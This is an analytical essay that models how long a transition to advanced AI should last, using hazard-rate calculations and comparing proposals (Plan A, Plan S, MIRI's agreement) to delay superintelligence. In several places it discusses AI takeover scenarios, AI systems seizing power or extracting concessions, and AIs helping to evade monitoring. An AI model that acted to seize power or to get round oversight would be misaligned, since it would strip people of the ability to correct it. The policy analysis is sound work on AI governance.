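Irreversible damage is the hardest problem for learning by trial and error. Bostrom points out that if the first failure leaves nobody able to learn from it, people have to foresee the danger and get their precautions right the first time. A long transition can help with such dangers only if people use the time to prevent them. Thirty years of learning from small errors in a pensions office would not necessarily prepare anyone for a single attempt by an AI system to seize power.

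### A model of the choice

We can illustrate these considerations with a small model that, like the earlier ones, uses invented numbers. Suppose people are considering two permanent constitutions for living with advanced AI. One would lead to a future worth 1 and the other to a future worth 0.2, but nobody can yet tell which is which. Choosing one now gives an even chance of each future, so it is worth 0.6 on average.

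The alternative is to keep a temporary arrangement going while people find out which constitution is better. Let μ now be the rate per year at which they identify and adopt the better one. Let λ be the hazard rate at which the arrangement fails, for example because a group seizes power and imposes the worse constitution. Either ending is permanent. *state space of x risk trajectories* similarly treats stably good and stably bad futures as absorbing states, which a system can enter but never leave.

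If both rates are constant, the chance of a good ending is

μ/(μ + λ).

For example, if a good ending is twice as likely as a failure in any given year, two-thirds of transitions end well. The transition lasts 1/(μ + λ) years on average, which is five years if μ and λ are both 0.1 and fifty if they are both 0.01. The chance of a good ending is 50% in both cases, so a longer transition is not in itself more likely to end well.

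Whether a longer transition is better depends on why it lasts longer. If the rate of bad endings (λ) and the rate of good endings (μ) both start at 0.1 per year, cutting λ to 0.02 raises the average length from 5 years to 8.3 and the chance of a good ending from 50% to 83%. Cutting μ to 0.02 instead lengthens the transition by the same amount but lowers the chance of a good ending to 17%. A government's arrangement may therefore last longer than expected either because the government has made it safer or because the government has stopped learning.

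The transition is worth more than settling now if

(μ × 1 + λ × 0.2)/(μ + λ) > 0.6,

which simplifies to λ < μ. With μ at 0.1 a year, the transition wins only if λ is below 0.1. At exactly 0.1 the two options are worth the same, even though the settlement is permanent and the transition lasts five years on average. More generally, if settling is worth E and failure is worth B, the transition wins if

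λ/μ < (1 − E)/(E − B).

| Value of settling now, E | Value if the transition fails, B | The transition wins if λ is below (with μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.033 |

A negative value means a future worse than no future at all. In the second row, failure leaves people only slightly worse off than settling would have, so it makes sense to keep trying even if failure is up to four times as likely as success. If the settlement on offer is already good, as in the last row, only a very safe transition justifies turning it down.

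λ depends on how often the conditions for course correction are met. Suppose that something goes seriously wrong every five years on average, and that each of the four conditions is independently met 80% of the time. All four are then met for only about 41% of errors (0.8⁴). The other 59% end the arrangement, so λ is about 0.12 (0.2 × 0.59), and people should settle. If each condition were met 90% of the time, λ would be about 0.07, and they should wait. Improving the weakest condition usually helps most. If three conditions are met 90% of the time and the fourth only 10% of the time, people correct about 7% of errors, and raising the fourth to 20% doubles that.

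### When the odds change over time

If the rates are constant, a transition that is worth continuing this year is worth continuing every year until it ends, but the rates are unlikely to stay constant. In most of the models of skill loss, people who delegate more to AI become less capable. If they became worse at judging constitutions, μ would fall.

Suppose μ starts at 0.1 and halves every five years, while λ stays at 0.05. Never settling is then worth 0.52, less than the 0.6 from settling now. But the best plan is to wait five years and then settle if nothing has been decided, which is worth about 0.64. People should continue as long as the next year's expected gain exceeds its expected loss, which in this example stops being true when μ falls to λ.

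This plan works only if the same settlement is still available in year five. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, as AIs became more likely to win a war, they could demand a larger share of everything in return for peace. In the model, waiting initially gains 0.02 a year. If the terms got worse by more than that each year, people would do best to settle immediately.

A rising risk of failure also limits how long waiting is worthwhile. If μ stays at 0.1 but λ starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.01 a year, waiting makes sense for five years. Failures could also become more damaging while staying equally likely. An AI system that misbehaves does more harm if it runs the army than if it runs a few warehouses. If λ stays at 0.05 and the value after a failure starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.02 a year, waiting stops being worthwhile after twenty years.

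So far the model has ignored what life is like during the transition. Suppose that each person now alive has a 2.5% chance of dying every year under any arrangement, and that a year of transition is worth x, compared with 0.6 for a year under the settlement. For these people, the transition is better if

λ < μ + 0.0625(x − 0.6).

If μ is 0.1 and life during the transition is good, say x = 0.8, the highest acceptable λ rises only from 0.100 to 0.113. But if μ is 0.01, the highest acceptable λ more than doubles, from 0.010 to 0.023. Many people would die during such a slow transition, so the quality of life during it is a large part of what they would get. To someone who gives equal weight to all the generations that might ever live, the transition years make almost no difference, and the comparison again depends on the endings.

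### Reasons not to settle early

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with better information. Bostrom argues that it is very large for humanity because people may be deeply confused about what a good future would be. He imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked wonderful but was dismal.

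Option value depends on people learning something during the transition. If people in the model can identify the better constitution only 80% of the time by the end of a successful transition, the good ending is worth 0.84 instead of 1, and λ has to be below 0.06. If they learn nothing, the good ending is worth 0.6, the same as settling now, so any risk is too much. Bostrom adds that people's values must not become corrupted while they wait. A society that had spent fifty years taking moral advice from subtly biased AI systems might be more confident in its judgment of the two constitutions and more likely to choose the wrong one.

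In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes the name "viatopia" for a temporary stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that would be like. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers look for. He rejects aiming for a utopia, because earlier generations' utopias mostly look dreadful now. He also thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time won't be enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. One version is the "long reflection", an idea that he and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted earlier, in which people are safe from calamity and take their time to work out what kind of society would be best.

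MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia might have includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and collective deliberation in which better arguments tend to win. In the model's terms, λ is very small and μ is fairly large, so people there should clearly wait. The harder question is what people should do if their society has few of these features and might lose the ones it has. MacAskill leaves concrete proposals to later essays.

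A second argument against settling early is that making the world safer can also make it permanently worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of governments that could form a strong world government and thereby cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But the world government would lock in more authoritarian rule and reduce the value of the future by 5% at all later times. Forming it would therefore keep 95% of the future's value, compared with an expected 99% without it. Someone following Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still choose the world government and lose about 4% of the future's expected value.

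The example depends on the loss being permanent. If the same world government were certain to dissolve after fifty years and do no lasting damage, people would lose 5% of the value of those fifty years, which is trivial compared with a 1% chance of losing the whole future. An opponent of permanent settlements could therefore support very strong temporary measures. The difficulty would be making sure that the government dissolved.

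### Reasons to settle

Early settlement may lose less value than this because, as Bostrom has suggested, many civilisations that start out good enough might gradually improve until they are close to the best possible. In dynamical terms, the best futures would have a wide basin of attraction, and people would only need to get inside it. Settling now might then be worth 0.95 instead of 0.6. In the model with μ at 0.1, a transition would be worth more than settling only if λ is below 0.007.

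*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the claim that nearly every surviving civilisation ends up near the best future. An immortal dictator might never find out what is morally best, or might find out and not care. Even without a dictator, people might be stuck with decisions their society made earlier. These are good objections, but they are weaker against the claim that a free and peaceful society would end up near the best future if it kept the power to revise its own rules, though such a society would not have settled very much.

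The most general reason to settle is uncertainty about λ, the hazard rate of a temporary arrangement. That hazard includes ordinary wars and pandemics as well as AI failures, and a period without disasters is little evidence of its size. People who already have good terms would take a serious risk by gambling them on a rate that nobody can measure.

A pause in AI development that is meant to keep options open can also reduce them and lead to a bad settlement that nobody chose. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) warns that a pause could create a control apparatus that gradually pushes the world towards totalitarianism. It also warns that a temporary ban might become permanent because nobody ever lifts it. This risk is greatest under a tightly enforced global agreement, since development could not continue anywhere else. Under looser enforcement, the work might continue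 in secret or in the least cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security might move it into the military.

Rivals can also remove the choice that waiting was meant to preserve. Real options theory, which economists use to study irreversible investments, generally favours waiting when the outcome is very uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment anyway, although they acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe. Tan models the race as a game in which each side tries to act before the other, and the losses from failure could far exceed the money invested. If one side waits and the other uses that time to decide the outcome, the side that waited gains no extra choice. Preserving the option value of a transition therefore requires the main rivals to wait together, or one side to have a large enough lead to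 wait alone without being overtaken.

### The cost of waiting to people now alive

About 62 million people die each year. Bostrom thinks that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so each year of delay could mean preventable deaths that the long-run comparison leaves out. He therefore considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares their situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die first.

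In his simplest calculation, people now have 40 years to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, they stop ageing and have 1,400 years, roughly what a healthy twenty-year-old's present death rate would give if it never rose. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it increases their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the medical assumption. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

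The next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at rate r, and let m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 be the yearly death rates before and after success. The best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. The formula balances next year's fall in the risk against next year's deaths.

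| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 50% |

In the first two rows, people launch when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to 19%, whatever it was at the start. That threshold is startlingly high, and it depends heavily on counting only people now alive. As Bostrom notes, earlier writers mostly took an impersonal view, which also counts people who might live later. On that view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile.

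Suppose that people care only about whether humanity survives, that the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that all other extinction risks total 0.1% a year until launch, after which superintelligence removes them. People should then wait about 38 years before launching, until the risk from AI is below 1%. If the other risks totaled 1% a year, they should wait about 17 years. The state risk for humanity is the yearly chance of extinction, which is much smaller than the state risk for a person now alive, a 2.5% yearly chance of dying.

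Bostrom's more detailed models change how long it is best to wait before launching superintelligence, but the wait is usually still not long. Discounting later years of life favours waiting, but it can favour launching sooner if superintelligence would also make life much better. If other medical advances were about to cut deaths from ageing by 90%, waiting fifty years might be reasonable, since most people would still expect to be alive. The old and the sick generally gain from an earlier launch, while healthy young people have less to lose from delay.

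He also thinks that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Researchers can learn much more from a system that is ready to launch than from its weaker predecessors, but progress slows once they have made the easiest discoveries. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore begins once the system exists and lasts between a few months and a few years, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can test the system, they should decide in advance how to respond to each result, because a fixed date would delay a safe system unnecessarily or launch a dangerous one too soon.

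In the simple model, recalculating the best delay doesn't postpone launch forever, as long as safety research makes progress. In an exchange about the paper, *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is "acceptable"*, a critic imagines that Bostrom's method gives a delay of three years, then gives three years again when people repeat the calculation three years later, so that they never launch. But in the third row of the table, the best wait is 3.9 years. After three of those years, the risk has fallen to about 6%, and the formula gives another 0.9 years.

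The critic's worry applies better to the people doing the waiting. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Delay could also continue without anyone being indecisive, if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. If several countries could launch, competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single international body might postpone the decision for ever.

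The number of lives lost to delay also depends on what people are delaying. A ban on superintelligence delays the medicine it might discover. Under shared control, superintelligence might already be designing drugs while humans keep a say in how to use them and in everything else. Most of the medical delay would then come from the time humans took to approve its work. A person with heart disease would have good reason to object to the ban, but much less to object to a fifty-year transition in which AI was already helping to develop treatments.

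### A stable procedure with open outcomes

People could make the procedure for correcting mistakes permanent and leave the decisions themselves open. Many democracies have done something like this for generations. Their governments and taxes change, but they keep holding elections, and if someone interferes with one, courts and voters try to restore the rules.

In dynamical systems terms, the set of states in which the procedure works could be an attractor, even if no single policy within it is. The procedure would recover from disturbances, while a change of policy would last until people changed their minds. MacAskill's list of features for a viatopia likewise includes both keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making the structures that do this hard to overturn.

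The model can describe such a society if the two constitutions become policies that people can change. Suppose a society under the worse policy has a 10% chance each year of switching to the better one, and a society under the better policy has a 2% chance each year of switching to the worse one. In the long run, the society spends five-sixths of its time under the better policy, so an average year is worth about 0.87. That is less than the 1 from a correct permanent choice, but much more than the 0.6 expected from a blind one.

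This calculation assumes that the procedure never fails. If it has even a 1% chance a year of failing for good, it lasts a hundred years on average, and the long-run value is that of whatever comes after. People might accept that if they expected to find something better within the century. Otherwise they would be hovering again, so the procedure itself has to be a stable equilibrium with a very low hazard rate, which requires protection against large shocks.

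One way to keep outcomes open is to make laws expire unless someone renews them. Forethought's essay on making the future better quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, because the earth belongs to the living. It also describes Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. The founding countries signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join.

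Intelsat is an encouraging case, but its members weren't governing a technology that might become better at negotiating than they were. With AI, expiry dates can be dangerous. If a law requiring human judges lapses after twenty years, anyone who wants to remove the judges only has to block its renewal. It would be safer to let grants of power to AI expire automatically and to keep protections for human decision-making in force until people repeal them.

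The essay also suggests that a law could expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing, because they might think much faster than humans. This would stop AI systems from spending the equivalent of thousands of years under rules written for a much earlier world. But if computing grew quickly, a law meant to last twenty years might expire after two, before legislators could agree on a replacement. A compromise would be to let the amount of computing trigger a review, and to keep the old law in force until human legislators had finished the review.

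The procedure also needs rules for changing itself. If a simple majority can abolish elections, one bad year could be enough to end them, but if nobody can ever change the procedure, its mistakes become permanent. People could require any change to pass several votes, held years apart. If each vote had a 20% chance of producing a majority for abolishing elections, and the votes were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.8%. But the votes would not be independent if the same AI systems advised voters every time. The delay would also hold up good reforms.

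The hardest rule to get right may be who can vote. Some AI systems might turn out to have interests that deserve representation, and permanently excluding them would be a grave error. But if each AI system had a vote, one that could copy itself a million times could gain a million votes. A society could leave the question open at first, with humans holding all the votes and a duty to reconsider the rule every ten years. These reviews would have to be more than a formality. If voters had reviewed the rule five times without changing it, they would need to find out whether they had been right each time or had just approved what their advisers drafted.

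## A worked case: proposals to delay superintelligence for a decade or more

Several groups have proposed agreements that would delay superintelligence and use the extra years to make it safer. The most detailed is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presented in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

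Some critics reject the premise. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, quotes Timothy B. Lee, who found the plan so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Much of the argument among people who do expect superintelligence soon is about how long such an agreement would last and what to do in the meantime.

### Plan A, Plan S and MIRI's agreement

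*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises Plan A year by year. In 2029 the two governments declare where their AI chips are, let each other's inspectors check, and pause all new training. Most other countries join within the year. In 2030 training resumes under shared rules. Developers publish nearly all their research, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods and nobody gains a large secret lead. The rules steer companies towards using more computing power instead of inventing better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the governments stop raising its capabilities. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, and in 2040 regulators let companies start moving carefully towards superintelligence.

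Life would still change quickly under Plan A. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and every American adult receives $45,000 that year from fees on computing power and robots. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that such growth is realistic. The payments would give voters a reason to keep the agreement, so slower growth could also make it less likely to last.

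Plan S is a shutdown in which governments halt frontier training and ban research into better algorithms, while people keep using the AI they already have. In the scenario, the halt has no end date. Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's six authors, says the version they find most appealing would last at least three to five years. After that, AI would advance to expert level and then to superintelligence, but much more slowly than under Plan A.

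The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has proposed an agreement with a similar purpose. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence until people could build it safely, which might take decades.

| Proposal | What happens to AI | When superintelligence could follow |
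|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Training pauses for about a year, then resumes until AI reaches top-expert level after some five years | After about ten years, if people are confident in its alignment |
| Plan S | Training stops for at least several years, then AI improves much more slowly | Within about 30–100 years, on Lifland's view, if the halt is durable |
| MIRI's agreement | Dangerous training and research stop, but existing AI stays in use | Once people can build it safely, perhaps after decades |

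None of these proposals aims for a permanent equilibrium. Plan A has the most definite ending. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that around 2040, once people are very certain that AIs are aligned, the AIs would get the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments would continue to make policy. Hamamoto reports that by then humans could no longer shut down all the AI systems. If a mistake in the AIs' goals went unnoticed until the handover, people might never be able to correct it.

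### How long an agreement might last

Lifland thinks there is roughly a 35–40% chance that a slowdown agreement would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. He attaches wide error bars to this and expects the two kinds of failure to contribute about equally. If the hazard rate is constant, the survival formula converts his estimate into an annual rate. A 35% chance of failure leaves a 65% chance that the agreement is intact after five years, so

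λ = −ln(0.65)/5 ≈ 0.086,

or 8.6% a year. A 40% chance of failure gives 10.2% a year. At these rates, half of all such agreements would fail within about seven to eight years.

| Years the agreement has to last | Chance it is intact, on Lifland's estimate | Chance it is intact at a hazard rate of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60–65% | 95% |
| 10 | 36–42% | 90% |
| 20 | 13–18% | 82% |
| 30 | 5–8% | 74% |

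At Lifland's hazard rate, a halt that needed thirty years would almost certainly fail. If the same rate applies to Plan A, its agreement has less than an even chance of lasting the ten years it needs. Hamamoto reports the scenario's objection that even a well-implemented Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". That objection isn't enough to show that Plan A is better. Plan A's supporters have to argue either that its agreement would last longer or that people would be better prepared when it failed.

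Arms control offers some evidence about how often international agreements fail. The Dutch think tank HCSS (2024) describes the arms control system as in disarray. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after Russia had violated it, and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. In 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Alexander adds the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

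These four agreements lasted about 31, 19, 12 and 2 years after taking effect. Four failures in 64 combined years of operation is a rate of about 6% a year, somewhat below Lifland's. That rate is probably too high for arms control in general, because the list includes only agreements that failed. Adding the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lowers it to about 3%.

However, a government could gain only a limited military advantage by cheating on one of these treaties, whereas it might hope to dominate everyone else permanently by cheating on an AI agreement. Lifland therefore has some reason to expect a higher rate. New START also illustrates his second kind of failure. It remained in force on paper for three years after Russia suspended its participation, until it expired in 2026. An AI agreement could likewise remain formally in force after inspectors are no longer allowed in.

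### Why Lifland prefers Plan A

Lifland argues that, however much time is available, people should let AI improve as far as they can while staying highly confident that it is safe. Better AIs can do more useful work, and researchers learn more from studying systems that are closer to dangerous. At his rate, the agreement has about a 25% chance of breaking down within three years. If it broke down after three years under Plan A, people would have three years of alignment research by increasingly capable AIs, and perhaps better tools for making decisions. Under Plan S, they would have had the same three years but got much less work out of their AIs.

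In the earlier model of when to settle, this means that AI help raises the rate at which people reach a good ending. Whether that help justifies an added risk depends heavily on the hazard rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that solving alignment takes twenty years under a halt (Plan S) but ten under Plan A, and that Plan A carries an extra 15% chance of catastrophe because regulators may misjudge which AI is safe to build. At Lifland's rate, Plan A succeeds 31–36% of the time and Plan S 13–18%. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, Plan A succeeds 77% of the time and Plan S 82%. To justify the extra risk, AI help has to save about two years at Lifland's rate and sixteen years at the lower one.

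Lifland accepts the general point. If agreements were very unlikely to weaken, he would consider the two plans close in value, with Plan S possibly better. He would still want people to build superintelligence eventually, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangerous during a halt.

Alexander gives two more reasons not to go too slowly. The AI Futures Project's team calculates that a government that hid a small share of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. And as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous AI that once needed a data centre the size of a city might run on a university department's computers, where inspectors could not be sure of finding it. Both problems get worse with time, so a halt that had worked well for ten or twenty years might then become more fragile. MIRI's ban on dangerous research is meant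 to slow the second problem, whereas Plan A requires developers to publish most of their research.

The AI Futures Project's published numerical comparisons don't settle the choice between these two plans. Hamamoto reports that Lifland's median estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI is 72% under Plan A and 25% in an almost unrestrained race. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and the table leaves out Plan S.

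### The case for a halt

Some critics accept that agreements break down but would still prefer a halt. Their first argument is that a halt is simpler. Nobody trains a new frontier AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators have to decide repeatedly which of dozens of companies' systems are safe enough, while keeping up the general momentum of AI development. Lifland concedes that the first phase of Plan S would be harder to get wrong. Regulators would face the same difficult judgements whenever training resumed, but would have had more time to prepare.

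The second argument is that a halt gives everyone a clear line to hold. Game theorists call such a line a Schelling point, one that people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. "No new training" is a good candidate, and a better one than "no AI better than the top human experts", because experts could disagree for months about whether a particular system had crossed the second line, and the system's owner would have an incentive to prolong the dispute. On this view, an agreement that lets AI development get close to the dangerous level could be weaker than one that stops it well before then.

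However, the boundary of a ban would be much less clear for research than for training. Human cloning, a taboo that Plan S's supporters often cite, is fairly easy to identify, but it is harder to tell whether a mathematician's paper on optimisation counts as research towards superintelligence. Enforcing a ban on such research might require intrusive surveillance, which could make the halt unpopular.

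The third argument is that AI might not speed up alignment research much. The work AIs do well may not be the work that limits progress in the field. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that humans working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He suspects that an honest answer would be to stop trying to build superintelligence by anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. If AI help saved no time, both plans in the numerical example would take twenty years, and Plan S would do better at any hazard rate.

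Soares still called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He thought Plan A probably wouldn't work as written but might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to Plan S. That would be full course correction, but it would require leaders to notice the evidence and give up a technology that was making their countries rich.

Supporters of a halt also have to say what people would do with the time. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter suggested raising human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising it across the whole population would be almost impossible within thirty years. At Lifland's rate, a halt has only a 5–8% chance of lasting that long, so the suggestion works only if people can make the halt much more durable.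 The team still said in the same discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson thinks the way Plan A raises capabilities could make its failure much more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study the fire. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that could begin once AI systems take over AI research. The wood is computing power, which keeps growing under Plan A while the agreement holds back better algorithms.

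Davidson works out from the AI Futures Project's own figures that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor of C, the explosion is therefore faster by a factor of

5^(log₁₀ C).

For 2033, C is 100 and the explosion is 25 times faster. For 2040, C is 10,000 and the explosion is 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without Plan A would take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

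These numbers are more worrying when combined with Lifland's. If the agreement begins in 2030 and his constant failure rate holds, there is a 35–38% chance that it fails between 2033 and 2040, when the explosion would be between 25 and 600 times faster. A government that broke the agreement could also immediately adopt algorithms that developers had published but the agreement had forbidden anyone to use, which would add to the danger. More countries and companies would have enough computing power to start an explosion, and each might be tempted to start one first for fear that another was about to.

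How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a lack of computing power would have prevented any sudden explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

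Preparation also matters. An explosion in 2037 would follow years of alignment research, some of it by expert-level AIs, and people might handle a fast explosion with that knowledge better than a slower one without it. Whoever started it could also choose to go slower than the maximum speed. But that possibility offers little reassurance, because the agreement would probably have broken down amid mutual suspicion, and in a race each side would be afraid to slow down.

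### Whether states would carry out the threat

Plan A addresses this problem by proposing mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement began. If the agreement broke down, the world would return to roughly the computing power it had before it began, and nobody would gain by cheating.

Davidson sees technical difficulties, since the other side would have to detect cheating and respond within days, before the intelligence explosion was over. But he worries most about whether governments would choose to respond at all. Plan A requires the side that has been cheated to strike even though the other would strike back. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear states from attacking each other would therefore discourage them from enforcing the agreement.

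The damage would also be enormous. To stop a cheating country from quickly rebuilding its data centres, a rival would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robot-run industries, and could expect to lose its own in return. Davidson thinks this would destroy most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. By 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides lost everything except the reserves they had kept from before the agreement.

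Another example with invented numbers shows why the threat might become less credible. Suppose a government values its present position at 1 and expects to be left with 0.4 after the mutual destruction. If it joins the race instead, its position is worth 0.6 if AI stays under control and nothing if it doesn't. The government should carry out the threat only if it thinks the race has more than a one-in-three chance of ending in a loss of control. A president who put that chance at 50% would act, but a successor who put it at 20% would not. If the country later depended so heavily on the new industries that destroying them would leave it with only 0.1, the chance would have to exceed 83%. The wealth the parties gained from the arrangement would then weaken it, as it did for the clans of Genoa.

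As one possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, because no president could back down. But humans would give up one of the most consequential decisions in the arrangement, and a false alarm could ruin both economies before anyone checked it.

### Limiting hardware instead

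Davidson's alternative reverses Plan A's rule. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories for AI, and companies would improve AI slowly through better software. If the agreement then broke down, there would be far less unused computing power to race with. A commenter in the discussion of Plan A favoured a similar policy of heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power, and thought that in many circumstances these alone might gain 15–30 years.

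The main drawback is that AI built this way may be harder to align. Developers with plenty of computing power can use very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can read, but developers short of it would have more reason to adopt efficient designs whose reasoning nobody can follow. Better software can also leak, so secret projects can get hold of it far more easily than a data centre. A hidden stock of chips also becomes more valuable to its owner when the rest of the world has less computing power.

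Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. He leans towards limiting hardware first because it is easier to reverse. If people found they couldn't trust the new software, they could still build more data centres. But if they began with Plan A and found they couldn't reliably detect cheating, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that millions of people had come to depend on. He expects people to be very reluctant to do that, so one of Plan A's methods for keeping progress reversible could itself be hard to reverse.

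Davidson is still broadly sympathetic to Plan A. He agrees that people will need to slow AI down at some point, and thinks the benefits of growing computing power for alignment might well outweigh the drawbacks he describes.

### Whether AI could make the agreement stronger

Lifland guesses that an agreement would be more likely to decline under Plan S than under Plan A, because the better AIs under Plan A could help develop technologies that stabilise it. In the scenario, lie detection becomes reliable for both AIs and humans in 2037, and a leader who was planning to cheat would need an excuse for refusing the test. A rising power can't guarantee that it will keep its promises later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight early. AI might reduce that incentive if it could enforce those promises.

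The agreement would need this help most at the start, when AI could provide the least. Lifland isn't confident about the overall effect either, because AI progress could also destabilise the agreement. AIs that are good at improving monitoring may be equally good at finding ways round it, so Davidson wants AIs everywhere to refuse to help anyone evade it. Better monitoring also wouldn't remove his main worry, because a government can be certain that its rival is cheating and still decide not to destroy its own economy in response.

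Lifland's five-year estimate is compatible with either outcome. If the hazard rate matches his estimate for the first five years and then halves because verification has improved, the agreement has a 46–52% chance of lasting ten years. If the rate instead doubles because cheating has become more rewarding, the chance is 22–27%. The parties could look for signs of which was happening by recording how long they took to settle disputes over inspections. If a dispute took two weeks to settle in the second year and three months in the fifth, the agreement would probably be getting weaker, even if nobody had been caught cheating.

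### What governments and companies have agreed

As of early October 2026, no binding international agreement to slow AI development existed. The main steps Hamamoto lists towards such an agreement are appeals. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the development of automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

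Hamamoto reports that five of the people who wrote Plan A estimated its chance of happening, with answers ranging from 3% to 15%. All five considered a nearly unrestrained race the most likely path, at between 25% and 50%.

The AI Futures Project has also changed its mind about where to start. In *AI 2040*, an international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation, but in August the group suggested that it may be better to regulate American companies first and then extend the rules to other countries. It argued that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer advanced algorithms to copy.

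On 30 September Kokotajlo cited estimates to a US Senate subcommittee that the leading laboratories use about half their computing power for AI research and development. He thought that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race significantly and leave more computing power for customers and safety research. Congress could pass such a limit without China's consent. A later Congress could repeal it, but until then American inspectors could practise some of the checks that a treaty would need.
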